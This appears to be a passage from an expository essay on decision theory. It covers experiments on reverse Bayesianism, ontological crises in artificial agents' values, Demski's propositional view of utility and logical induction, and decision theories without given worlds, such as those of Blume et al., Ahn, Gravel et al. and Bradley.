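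So the agent can make the fine divisions needed to measure probability over the whole series, and never has to make them all at once. This weakens the case for assuming that an agent already has an atomless algebra. But Dietrich's theorem is about Savage's acts, and it doesn't show that preferences among Jeffrey's propositions would work the same way.

The three rules don't determine the value of the swim, because they apply only to concepts that the agent has in both contexts. Once she divides "a swim" into swims with and without cramp, the old outcome is no longer one of her concepts. Dietrich points out that even stronger rules would allow an agent to value a coarse outcome above both of its parts. Probabilities can also change when an agent draws new distinctions. Someone might think a war between two countries likely when she thinks of it simply as "war", but unlikely once she considers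 that one of them would have to attack first and that neither is inclined to. Bradley would require her to keep the old probability, but she seems to have a good reason to lower it, since she had never considered how the war would start.

### Laboratory tests

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, which shares its title with Karni and Vierø's paper, tested whether people keep the old probability ratios. In their first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 balls worth 190 tokens, without being told these numbers. They then estimated the probability of each prize under a payment rule that rewarded accuracy. The experimenters revealed a hidden second urn, emptied its 15 balls into the first, and asked again. The new balls were all worth 15 tokens for some participants and 375 for others. About half the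 participants had heard beforehand that new balls might be added, and the rest had heard only that the original urn contained exactly two prizes.

The new balls reduced the true share of the 80-token balls from 0.4 to 0.32 and that of the 190-token balls from 0.6 to 0.48. Participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts, and the ratio between the two hardly moved:

| Group | Average change in the ratio | Corrected p-value |
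|---|---|---|
| No warning, low new prize | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| No warning, high new prize | −0.039 | 1.000 |
| Warning, low new prize | 0.016 | 1.000 |
| Warning, high new prize | −0.007 | 0.043 |

In the one group with a statistically significant deviation, 61 of 100 participants moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, but the average change was tiny. Only 68 of 343 participants kept exactly the same ratio, so the result describes averages better than individuals.

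The second experiment had 174 participants, who drew 30 times from each of four virtual urns. Each urn contained 100 marbles of two to four colors, and the participants didn't know which colors to expect. After every draw they estimated the share of each color they had seen and of "any other". When a new color appeared, the ratios between their estimates for the colors already seen did not change significantly after correction for multiple tests. Some of this stability may be due to inertia, since in one comparison 35 of 84 participants left their estimates unchanged, possibly because a button let them refill the old numbers. Participants also made the familiar mistake of giving the new color and further unseen colors together a higher probability than they had just given to "any other".

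Becker and colleagues report that about a third of these participants still expected an unseen color after the last draw. But in the first experiment, 327 of the 344 participants gave zero probability to an unknown prize before the surprise, including 182 of the 193 whom the experimenters had warned. This makes it hard to describe people's expansion as the refinement of a catch-all, because a catch-all with probability zero has no probability to divide.

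In both experiments, the urn's old contents stayed in it, so keeping the ratio was the correct response to the evidence. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, registered a follow-up without this guarantee. The 241 participants drew 40 times from each of three urns and knew that the mixture might change after the 30th draw from the first urn, the 20th from the second and the 10th from the third. Half also knew that any new mixture would contain five equally common colors. The resulting article, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that people eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one when such a change is possible, and otherwise don't systematically deviate from reverse Bayesianism.

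All these participants knew what a colored marble was before they saw a new one, so the experiments show much more about how people respond to an unexpected possibility than to a new concept. The experiments did not test whether people value something the same after learning to divide it into finer cases.

### When old concepts do not divide

Replacing an ontology is hardest for an agent whose goal someone specified in advance in the old terms. Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). If an artificial agent has a utility function on the states of its world model, and it then adopts a more accurate model with different states, the utility function is not defined on any of the new states.

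De Blanc proposed translating between the models. The agent looks for probabilistic maps from old states to new ones and back, chosen so that the two models' predictions of where each action leads match as closely as possible. It then gives each new state the probability-weighted average utility of the old states it maps to. If a new state maps to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.1, the new state is worth 9.

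This gives the agent something to aim for, but the translation can preserve only distinctions already in the old model. If swims with and without cramp both map to the old state "a swim", both are worth 10, and the agent learns about cramp but is indifferent to it. The swimmer reached −15 because she could evaluate cramp in terms of pain, which she already disliked, and drowning, which she already feared. An agent's old values may not help with what Dietrich calls radical unawareness, such as unawareness of a flavor unlike anything the agent has ever tasted.

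Several translations may also fit an old concept equally well. Someone who wanted fireworks in two towns to go off at the same moment can now want them to go off together as judged by people on the ground. But if she cared about events on two spacecraft flying apart at high speed, each crew would have its own standard of simultaneity, and her old preference would give her no reason to choose one over the other.

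Demski hopes to avoid the crisis by starting from the agent's point of view. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* he argues that beliefs are about whatever the agent can think about, so tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. If an agent values human welfare directly, a new theory of particles need not change its values. If its utility function were instead defined on physical configurations, the agent would have to work out again which configurations contain human welfare.

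A reviewer of the essay agrees that the problem is real and that defining preferences on high-level concepts is more natural, but thinks that Jeffrey and Bolker provide "some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change their desirabilities, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski hopes to obtain all this from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language as one reasons about them, but the reviewer finds that he has not shown that this is possible.

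The objection is correct about Jeffrey and Bolker. Their axioms apply to a ranking at one time, and the swimmer can satisfy them before and after her discovery whichever answer she gives. Mahtani's cases suggest that the missing rule will have to refer to the grounds of an agent's attitudes, which a ranking doesn't include. Adding utility functions doesn't solve the problem. Karni and Vierø use them, as does Dietrich, and both accounts leave some of the same questions open. Starting from propositions helps when physics changes if the concepts the agent cares about survive the change, but not if those concepts have to be abandoned.

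The reviewer adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism solves the ontology problem without giving up utility functions. Infra-Bayesian theories replace a single probability with a set of them and, roughly speaking, judge each option by its worst expected value across the set. In the physicalist version, utility depends on which computations the universe carries out, so the agent can change its theory of matter without changing what its utility function is about. The reviewer acknowledges a drawback, the monotonicity principle, which implies, roughly, that running an additional computation can never make things worse, so such an agent could not object to a computation merely because it produced suffering.

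## Is a bounded reasoner better described by values on propositions?

Demski starts from propositions partly in the hope that an agent's values would survive a change of physics. Demski also argues that a reasoner with limited computing power has to be able to work out how good things are, and that it can more plausibly do this for propositions than for complete worlds.

### Reductive utility and its alternative

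Demski's target in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* is a view he calls reductive utility, which has three tenets:

- Worlds are physical configurations. An agent's beliefs are about the ways the universe could be, and each way is a complete arrangement of its basic ingredients, such as quarks.
- Utility is a function of these worlds. Two worlds with the same physical facts have the same utility, so there are no extra moral facts for the agent to be uncertain about.
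- The utility function is computable. For any margin of error, a program can read the description of a world and, after finitely many steps, print a number within that margin of the world's utility.

A program that approximates a world's utility and then stops has read only a finite part of the world's description, which may be infinitely long. The unread part can therefore change the utility by no more than the program's margin of error allows.

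The usual argument for the computability tenet is that an agent must be able to calculate its utility function in order to use it. Demski replies that an agent never needs the utility of a complete world, only values for the propositions it is considering and a way to revise them. One reader of the essay gave the example of a general at war. She cannot calculate her chance of victory from everything she knows, but she can tell that some actions make victory more likely, which is enough to act on.

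Jeffrey's framework suits the view that a bounded reasoner has values on propositions, because it does not separate utility from expected utility. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. One reader objected that when he judges an action, he asks what would probably happen and how good that would be, which sounds like assigning probabilities and utilities to outcomes. But Jeffrey's formula also averages the values of different cases, weighted by their probabilities. The two accounts differ only over whether dividing the cases further eventually reaches ones whose value is basic, and introspection is unlikely to settle that.

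### The button

Demski's main example is about computability. Suppose an agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 regardless of the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can describe each world by an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for the day she presses and a 0 for every other day.

No program can compute this utility function, even to within a margin of 1. Given the string of all zeros, such a program would have to stop at some point, say after reading 1,000 digits, and print a number near −10. It would then print the same number for the string whose only 1 is in the 1,001st place, although that world is worth 10.

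The value of the agent's situation is still easy to compute. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to never pressing and 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ to pressing on day n (1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2). After n idle days, the later days together have prior probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, and never pressing has 1/2. Her chance of ever pressing is therefore 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ / (2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + 1/2) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ). If this chance is p, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

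| Idle days | Chance that she ever presses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

She never has to inspect an infinite string. She would also press the button at once, since "I press it today" is worth 10.

The worlds can be described differently, with a first digit that settles the utility by being 1 if she ever presses the button and 0 if she never does. Demski points out that this code contains a string that describes no world, a 1 followed by zeros forever, on which she presses eventually but not on any day. Any code contains such strings if a program can read from every string both whether she ever presses and whether she presses on any given day. For every n, there is a string on which she presses eventually but not in the first n days. By a compactness argument, a single string therefore fits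 this description for every n. It resembles an ultrafilter on Bolker's algebra, which can contain every proposition in a series without containing their conjunction.

Bolker's theory can represent this agent's ranking. "I don't press in the first n days" narrows to "I never press" as n grows, and its value falls toward −10, as the continuity axiom requires. But this depends on her assigning probability 1/2 to never pressing. If she were certain that she would press eventually, "I never press" would have probability zero and drop out of the ranking. The value of her situation would then stay at 10 however long she waited.

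The calculation doesn't need Jeffrey's framework, however. Someone with an ordinary probability distribution over worlds and an uncomputable utility function can do the same calculation and get the same numbers. Demski later said that the essay had conflated three points: that we can define beliefs directly on propositions, that we can do the same for values, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange if the values of propositions come first. He called the contrast between reductive utility and his own view a false dichotomy that he had set up for illustration. The button example is an argument against the computability tenet, which a believer in worlds can give up.

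### Pressing when a random program halts

A reviewer commenting under the essay asks how often the values of propositions are computable when the utility function is not. The reviewer keeps Demski's utilities but changes the probabilities. Someone picks a program at random by tossing a coin for each binary digit, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A given three-digit program then has probability 1/8. A machine runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts at step n.

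This process is easy to simulate, but no program can compute the probability that the machine ever presses the button. That probability is the total probability of all programs that halt, called Chaitin's constant. To see why it can't be computed, suppose we knew that it lay between 11/16 and 12/16. We could run all programs side by side until those that had halted had a total probability of at least 11/16. Any program of up to four digits that was still running would have probability at least 1/16. It would have to run forever, because halting would bring the total to at least 12/16, more than the constant. Knowing the constant more precisely would tell us whether longer programs halt, but Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for all programs.

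An agent who knows how the machine works therefore cannot compute the value of her situation. In principle she can compute the probability that the machine presses within 100 days, or within a million. These probabilities rise toward the constant, but she can never tell how far below it they are.

The example shows that values on propositions aren't always easier to compute. It doesn't favor uncomputable utility functions on worlds, which give the same uncomputable average. The computability tenet is useful because it lets a reasoner estimate expected values. Suppose pressing on day n is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ and never pressing is worth 0. This utility function is computable because events after day 100 can change the value by at most 0.0003. Running 10,000 randomly chosen programs for 100 steps each would usually estimate the expected value to within about 0.05.

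The reviewer doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions and would rather understand the computable ones first. But the preference in Demski's example is not unusual. Someone who hopes that humanity never dies out, and would be no happier with a very late extinction than with a fairly late one, has a preference of the same form. It seems odd to deny that she has this preference because her expected utility is hard to calculate.

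Demski told another reader that Jeffrey's framework doesn't require probabilities to add up over infinitely many propositions, since an agent cannot enforce such a rule by checking finitely many of her beliefs. This would let an agent avoid Chaitin's constant. If probabilities only have to add up over finitely many cases, the chance that the machine ever presses must be at least as high as its chance of pressing within n days, for every n, but it can be higher than the limit of those chances. The agent could set it at 1, which would give some probability to the machine's pressing eventually but not on any day.

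Demski's reply does not work in Bolker's version of the theory. Bolker's continuity axiom makes the probability of "the machine presses at some time" the limit of the probabilities that it presses within the first n days, and that limit is Chaitin's constant. The reply therefore relies on a theory without an axiom that Bolker needed for his representation theorem.

### More propositions than sentences

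A limited reasoner cannot meet several of the idealizations in Bolker's theory, including continuity and the size of the algebra. Most propositions in the completed coin algebra have no sentence to express them, and the same is true of every infinite complete algebra. Any infinite Boolean algebra contains an infinite list of possible propositions that are incompatible with each other, such as "the first head comes on toss 1", "the first head comes on toss 2" and so on. If the algebra is complete, every selection from this list has a disjunction, and different selections have different disjunctions. By an argument of Georg Cantor's, no numbered list can contain all the selections, because it would leave out the selection that includes the nth proposition exactly when the nth selection on the list does not. Every infinite complete algebra therefore has at least as many propositions as there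 are points on a line, whether or not it has atoms.

This rules out a separate attitude to each proposition, but not a general rule for assigning them. A reader of Demski's essay remarked that one can understand a probability distribution over the real numbers without imagining every real number. In the version of the button with 0.9ⁿ, a short program assigns a utility to each of uncountably many strings. Similarly, a program could estimate the desirability of a proposition from better and better approximations to it, each about finitely many tosses. So the number of objects doesn't favor either worlds or propositions, because a finite agent works with finite descriptions in both cases.

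### Sentences that mean the same

In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number. Frank Cole showed in 1903 that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" is therefore the same proposition as "0 = 1" in any Boolean algebra that respects arithmetic. Bolker excludes the impossible proposition from the preference ranking, so his theory does not allow Mersenne any attitude toward something he believed.

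Philosophers call this idealization logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) separates several forms of it, including the requirement that an agent know everything that follows from what she knows, and the weaker requirement that she treat equivalent sentences alike. A Boolean algebra builds in the weaker one. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that assuming logical omniscience is unrealistic when an agent is offered a bet on a remote digit of pi, and that it leads to contradictions when the agent's surroundings can contain a description of the agent.

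Even without arithmetic, equivalence can be hard to recognize. Checking whether two sentences about 60 yes/no questions are equivalent by going through every combination of answers means considering 2⁶⁰ cases, which would take about 36 years at a billion cases per second. For the sentences of arithmetic, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no program, even with unlimited time, can compute a probability that gives 1 to everything provable from the standard axioms and adds up over sentences that are provably incompatible.

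The proof is by contradiction. It uses such a program to go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, and for each keeps either the sentence or its negation, whichever the program shows to have positive probability together with everything kept so far. At least one of the two must have positive probability, and the program will show this after finitely many steps by printing an estimate larger than its margin of error. The result would be a program that settles every sentence of arithmetic without contradiction, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

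A condition like Bolker's continuity makes the problem much worse for a bounded reasoner. Logicians have often required the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it. Mercier and colleagues show that any probability function that meets this condition and gives 1 to everything provable must also give 1 to every truth of arithmetic. So if an agent treats "some number has property F" as the infinite disjunction of its instances, Bolker's axiom requires her to be certain of every arithmetic truth.

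Without that condition, Mercier and colleagues can construct probabilities that a program approaches in the limit. They don't think this is much help to "finite beings like us," because we can't tell at any stage how close the program has come.

The fixed prior is a related idealization. In the standard theory, an agent starts with one probability function and changes it only by learning that some proposition is true. Jeffrey relaxed this to allow for uncertain evidence, such as a voice that might be Gielgud's. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) defends Jeffrey's position that beliefs can change rationally without any proposition becoming certain. But neither rule describes how Cole's factorization of 2⁶⁷ − 1 changed beliefs. If everyone's probabilities already ruled out "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime", his result could not have changed their belief about it.

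### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the fixed probability function with market prices. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Every day the reasoner prices some of the shares, while a slow process of proof settles more and more sentences. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is fast if the time needed to compute it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

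Suppose the reasoner keeps encountering new sentences and pricing both the sentence and its negation at $0.60. Each time, a trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and later pays out $1, because exactly one of the two is true. If this went on forever, the trader's profits would be unlimited. The prices of a sentence and its negation must therefore eventually add up to about $1, though they can be off on any particular day.

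Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices by simulating a market of traders. Demski's *Market Logic I* (2025) describes a simplified market that works on the same principle. In the simplest case, Alice has 30 cents and wants to bet that a sentence is true, and Bob has 70 cents and wants to bet against it. At a price of 30 cents, Alice buys one share and Bob sells one. Whoever is right ends up with the dollar, and the market maker who sets the price risks nothing. Traders who predict well grow richer, so they have more influence on later prices.

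Logical induction relaxes each of the idealizations just discussed. Its market trades in sentences, which can be listed, and prices finitely many of them each day, so it doesn't need infinite disjunctions. Equivalent sentences can have different prices until someone discovers the equivalence, after which traders will buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Prices can also change because of a calculation, with no new evidence about the world. Mersenne could have priced "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" at $0.90, and the price would have fallen to zero when Cole multiplied the factors.

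Logical induction's guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor's prices converge to a probability that gives 1 to every provable sentence, and by the theorem of Mercier and colleagues no program can compute that limit. If we replaced the inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Logical induction is therefore a theory of what it means to improve one's opinions by thinking, but it describes actual thinkers poorly at any given moment.

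*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents the 2016 criterion as one answer to how an agent should estimate whether another program will cooperate before it has found a proof either way. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, but with finitely many propositions and a single round of betting. A model's price for a proposition is the probability that the model answers yes. If the model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.55 to its negation, a trader can sell half a share of each for a total of 0.575 and pay out 0.5, for a sure profit of 0.075. Prices should also not depend on the wording or language of the question, which is a testable version of treating equivalent sentences alike. Because there are finitely many propositions, the algebra they generate has atoms.

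Demski has gone in the opposite direction and removed more assumptions. The argument that the prices of a sentence and its negation must add up to $1 assumes that the bet will eventually pay out one way or the other. *Market Logic I* mentions an unpublished version of logical induction by Sam Eisenstat that does without this assumption, and describes a market in goods that need not be propositions at all. The number of goods can grow over time. *Market Logic II* (2025) then asks which logic describes the contracts that traders can build from these goods. Selling a good short acts as "not", so if G costs $0.30, "not G" is worth $0.70. There are two kinds of "or" and two kinds of "and":

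| Connective | What the contract is worth | G with "not G" | G with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| "or" | the higher of the two prices | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| "or" | the sum of the prices, up to $1 | $1 | $0.60 |
| "and" | the lower of the two prices | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| "and" | the amount by which the sum exceeds $1 | $0 | $0 |

In a Boolean algebra, "G or not G" is certain and "G or G" is the same as G. Here neither kind of "or" has both properties unless G is priced at $0 or $1. Demski suggests this is a logic for vague ideas that nobody has made precise yet. That would fit a reasoner with unfinished concepts better than Bolker's algebra does, but he describes the work as incomplete and hurried. He believes these connectives are enough to approximate every contract of the kind he considers, but he has not proved it.

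### From prices to values

Demski's essay proposes that a logical inductor could have values as well as beliefs, with no utility function underneath. Suppose the market also trades shares that pay U dollars, where U is how well things turn out on a scale from 0 to 1. We can then define the value of a proposition A as

value of A = (price of a share that pays U if A is true, and nothing otherwise) / (price of A)

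If the two prices are $0.30 and $0.50, the value of A is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. This is Bolker's quotient v(A) / P(A), with prices in place of measures. Both kinds of price should add over incompatible propositions, so the values should average as desirabilities do.

Part of this has already been proved. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to extract expectations for U from the prices of sentences when a formula in the reasoner's language defines U, and they prove that these expectations add up in the limit. The button example meets this condition, with U equal to 1 if she ever presses and 0 if she doesn't. The language also doesn't need to refer to worlds. So a reasoner can have values on propositions that approach Jeffrey's formula without ever satisfying it exactly.

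The rest is a sketch, starting with where U comes from when no formula defines it. Demski suggests that rewards or human judgments could supply the payments, but also considers shares that never pay anything. Their price would be like that of a collector's item, and trading would only make the values more coherent with each other. A reasoner with perfectly coherent values of this kind could value anything.

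Choice is a harder problem. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant considers a program that uses a logical inductor to choose between 5 and 10, and whose utility U is the number it chooses. The logical induction criterion does not guarantee that it ends up choosing 10. Suppose the price of "it chooses 10" is $0.001, and a share that pays U in that case costs $0.0002. With U scaled so that 10 is worth 1 and 5 is worth 0.5, choosing 10 appears to be worth only 0.2, so the program chooses 5. A trader can buy the underpriced shares, but they pay only if the program chooses 10. Because it chooses 5, he loses his money and the mistake persists. Jeffrey's agent has a value for every act she thinks possible, but logical induction does not ensure that the values of acts she never performs are sensible.

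The button causes trouble again if the agent gains by waiting. If pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, for example, she can reason every day that she will press later, for slightly more, and so never press. Demski grants that an agent based on logical induction could do this. No day's evidence refutes "I will press eventually", and the logical induction criterion does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no program can settle. Her belief is as coherent as the string on which she presses eventually but on no particular day.

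Logical induction also does not explain how to value new concepts. The 2016 construction fixes its language in advance, so a reasoner can discover theorems but cannot gain a new concept such as cramp. Demski's 2025 essays allow new goods to enter the market, but the essays develop the market's logic and do not discuss utility.

Oesterheld and colleagues have a more developed account of choice without logical omniscience. Their agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward after each. It keeps testing every hypothesis that is efficient to compute, however often the hypothesis has failed, and follows the ones that yield the rewards they predict. This testing addresses Garrabrant's difficulty because it sometimes makes the agent take the option it thinks is worse. But the theory covers only the options in each decision and their rewards. It doesn't assign values to propositions that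 nobody can choose, such as that it will rain tomorrow, which Jeffrey ranked on the same scale as acts.

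## Which other theories start without given worlds?

An agent that learns only from options and rewards never needs a list of possible worlds. Some economists and philosophers have dropped the list for the simpler reason that real decisions don't come with one. Someone thinking of buying 100 shares can describe her options, but she isn't given the states of the world that the result depends on. Savage assumed that she works out the states as she thinks the problem through. Theories without the list have to give her something else to rank. Theorists have tried programs, sets of lotteries and conditionals, and the choice affects whether the domain can be finite and whether the theory ends up with worlds after all.

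### Ranking programs

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, let the agent rank programs. She has a finite stock of yes/no questions, called tests, and a finite stock of simple choices. She builds programs from them with "if … then … else". Suppose the only test is whether it is hot, and the only choices are lemonade and cocoa. Every program then amounts to one of four, which she ranks in this order:

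| Program, from best to worst | Value if heat has probability 0.6 and lemonade is worth 1 in any weather | Value if heat has probability 0.1 and lemonade is worth 20 in heat and 1 in cold |
|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | 1 | 2.9 |
| If hot, lemonade, else cocoa | 0.6 | 2 |
| If hot, cocoa, else lemonade | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Cocoa | 0 | 0 |

The main axiom is cancellation. It applies to two lists of programs, paired row by row, that lead to the same choices the same number of times however the tests come out. If she ranks the left-hand program at least as high as the right-hand one in every row but the last, then in the last row she must rank the right-hand program at least as high. For example, suppose the left-hand list is "lemonade" and "cocoa", and the right-hand list is "if hot, lemonade, else cocoa" and "if hot, cocoa, else lemonade". In either weather, each list serves lemonade once and cocoa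 once. She ranks "lemonade" above "if hot, lemonade, else cocoa", so the axiom requires her to rank "if hot, cocoa, else lemonade" at least as high as "cocoa", which she does.

Longer lists rule out subtler mistakes. Suppose tea is also available, and she prefers

- lemonade in heat and cocoa in cold to the reverse,
- cocoa in heat and tea in cold to the reverse, and
- tea in heat and lemonade in cold to the reverse.

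Blume and colleagues give a transitive ranking of nine options that has this pattern and satisfies a version of the sure-thing principle. Cancellation rules it out, because the three programs she prefers serve each drink once whatever the weather, and so do their reverses. Domotor's projectivity axiom plays the same role for propositions, but counting is enough here.

Blume and colleagues prove that a complete ranking obeys cancellation exactly when it can be represented using some set of states and outcomes, a probability function and a utility function. The states can be the atoms of the algebra of tests, which here are "hot" and "cold". The representation therefore includes worlds, but each is only a complete set of answers to the questions the agent asks.

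The ranking constrains her probabilities very little. If lemonade is the same outcome in any weather, as in the middle column, any probability of heat above 1/2 fits the ranking. If lemonade in heat and lemonade in cold can be different outcomes, as in the last column, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits. The theorem allows both treatments of lemonade because it constructs the outcomes too. Blume and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to talk of beliefs and desires here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

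An agent who can't compare some programs needs more states. Each state combines a set of answers with one way of completing her ranking, as if she were uncertain what she will turn out to prefer. When the outcomes are fixed sums of money, states can also differ in ways her tests don't describe. For example, an agent with no tests might rank $50,000 above 100 Google shares and the shares above $0. With a single state, the shares would have to be worth exactly one of the two sums. Two states allow her ranking, because Google can be a good investment in one and a bad investment in the other.

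The theory also suits reasoners who miss equivalences. McNeil and colleagues reported in 1982 that 18 percent of participants preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when told how many patients survived, and 44 percent when the same data were given as deaths. The theory treats "90 of 100 survive the operation" and "10 of 100 die" as separate tests, which are equivalent for an agent only if she takes their equivalence as an axiom.

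The agent can even fail to recognize that two sentences are logically equivalent. To allow this, Blume and colleagues limit her to finitely many tests and assign each test a truth value separately in each state, so some states are impossible worlds where "it is hot" and "it is not hot" are both true. The theorem still holds. She may now rank "if hot, lemonade, else cocoa" above "if not hot, cocoa, else lemonade", though she must still treat "if hot, lemonade, else lemonade" as plain lemonade. Bolker's algebra cannot represent her because it treats equivalent sentences as identical.

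### Sets of lotteries

Ahn (2008), in *Ambiguity without a state space*, keeps outcomes and drops states. The agent ranks sets of lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to each of finitely many prizes. A patient may know that a treatment's survival rate lies in some range and have no idea what states of the world would settle it. As Gravel, Marchant and Sen (2016), in *Conditional Expected Utility Criteria for Decision Making under Ignorance or Objective Ambiguity*, set out the theory, the value of a set A is

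value(A) = (1 / μ(A)) × ∫ u dμ, where the integral is over A

Here u gives the utility of each lottery and μ gives its weight. This is the desirability formula with lotteries in place of points. The axioms also closely resemble Bolker's. Ahn assumes averaging, balancedness (a counterpart of impartiality), and two continuity conditions.

If the prizes are living and dying, each lottery is a survival chance between 0 and 1, so the lotteries form a line segment. Compare a treatment with a known survival chance of 0.5 and one whose chance could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. With u equal to the chance and weight spread evenly, the two tie. Ahn's formula can express a dislike of the unknown in two ways:

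| Utility of chance p | Weight on chance p | Known chance of 0.5 | Chance between 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | even | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √p | even | 0.707 | 0.696 |
| p | proportional to 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.44 |

In the middle row, utility rises more slowly as the chance improves, so the range is only as good as a known chance of about 0.48. In the last row, the patient gives more weight to the worse chances.

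Ahn's agent also ranks single lotteries, such as a chance of exactly 0.5. Averaging kept such points, which have probability zero, out of Bolker's ranking. Ahn avoids this by restricting which sets the agent ranks. Apart from single lotteries, each set must consist of a region together with its boundary, so "between 0.2 and 0.8, or exactly 0.9" is not in the ranking and averaging never applies to it. Single lotteries can therefore have their own utilities, as worlds do in other theories. But the domain can't be finite, since every ranked set with more than one lottery contains as many lotteries as there are points on a line.

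### Copies instead of halves

Gravel and colleagues object that a climate regulator gets a handful of studies, each with its own probability distribution, rather than a continuum of temperature forecasts. In their theory, the agent ranks finite sets of objects, which can be lotteries or plain outcomes. A set's value is again a weighted average, here of its members' utilities. If one forecast has weight 3 and utility 8, and another has weight 1 and utility 4, the pair is worth (3 × 8 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 7.

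Each single object is an atom here, so the observer can't measure weights by halving, and the proof uses copies instead. Suppose A and B rank equally. A copy of B is another set that doesn't overlap B, ranks equally with it, and ties with it in the test for equal probability. If B and two copies together tie with A in that test, then B has a third of A's weight. This is like measuring a long rod by laying short ones end to end. The method needs an endless supply of new objects.

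Gravel and colleagues ensure a sufficient supply of objects with a condition they call richness, which forces the universe of objects to be infinite even though every set in the ranking is finite. Their domain is also further from logic than Bolker's. It has no "not A", since the complement of a finite set is infinite, and the weights have no finite total, since one can always add another copy. They suspect that richness is stronger than necessary. It excludes some ordinary agents, such as one who gives all sums of money equal weight and whose utility rises smoothly with money.

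### Adding "if" to Jeffrey's propositions

Bradley keeps Jeffrey's propositions and adds conditional prospects, such as "if it is hot, we drink lemonade, and if it is cold, we drink cocoa". In an earlier version, *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (1998), Bradley interprets a preference between two such sentences as Jeffrey would, as a preference for one piece of news over another.

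Bradley claims that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are restrictions of this larger theory to different kinds of prospect. Savage's is the restriction to conditionals whose consequents are specific enough to include the antecedent, as "lemonade in hot weather" includes the heat. But Savage also requires a ranking of every function from states to consequences, and Bradley grants that this is incompatible with the restriction.

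Conditionals let an observer find probabilities directly. In the lemonade example, the whole weekend was worth 5.3, hot weather 5.5, and lemonade in hot weather 10. Bradley sets the value of the certain proposition at zero, so these become 0, 0.2 and 4.7. The prospect "if it is hot, we drink lemonade" improves only the hot days, so it is worth 0.6 × (4.7 − 0.2) = 2.7. An observer who knows the values 2.7, 4.7 and 0.2 can calculate the probability of heat as 2.7 / (4.7 − 0.2) = 0.6. Jeffrey's theory has no proposition whose value can be used to calculate the probability in this way.

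Bradley uses a method of Ramsey's to get the values themselves. It relies on a fair coin that makes no difference to how the agent values anything else. If she values "if heads, X" the same as "if heads, A, and if tails, B", then X is worth as much as A and B combined. With A worth 2 and B worth 3, each prospect is worth 2.5, so X is worth 5. Bradley assumes that such an X always exists, and that for every prospect there is another whose value is equal in size and opposite in sign.

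Repeated doubling then makes desirability unbounded above and below, which already fixes the probabilities in Bolker's theory. So the conditionals aren't solely responsible for the firmer uniqueness result as Bradley states it. He says that one could limit the assumption to prospects between certain bounds, though the mathematics would be harder, and the conditionals would then matter more. They also let him do without impartiality, and he considers it an advantage that his method depends less on expected utility theory for its justification.

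The cost is in the logic. Suppose the train has a 0.3 chance of being late, and a 0.6 chance if it rains. Bradley wants "if it rains, the train is late" to have probability 0.6. He also treats "if A, then if B, then C" as equivalent to "if A and B, then C". Two results follow:

- "If the train is late, then if it rains, the train is late" is certain.
- "If the train is not late, then if it rains, the train is late" is impossible.

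If conditionals obeyed the ordinary laws of probability, averaging over whether the train is late would give the conditional a probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, which contradicts the 0.6. Bradley therefore requires probabilities to add up only over factual propositions, and he denies that the prospects as a whole form a Boolean algebra. Conditionals that share an antecedent do form one, so classical logic still holds among claims about what happens if it rains.

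One of Bradley's remaining laws is also controversial. Suppose a coin would land heads or tails if tossed. The law implies that either it would land heads if tossed or it would land tails if tossed. This inference is invalid in David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals.

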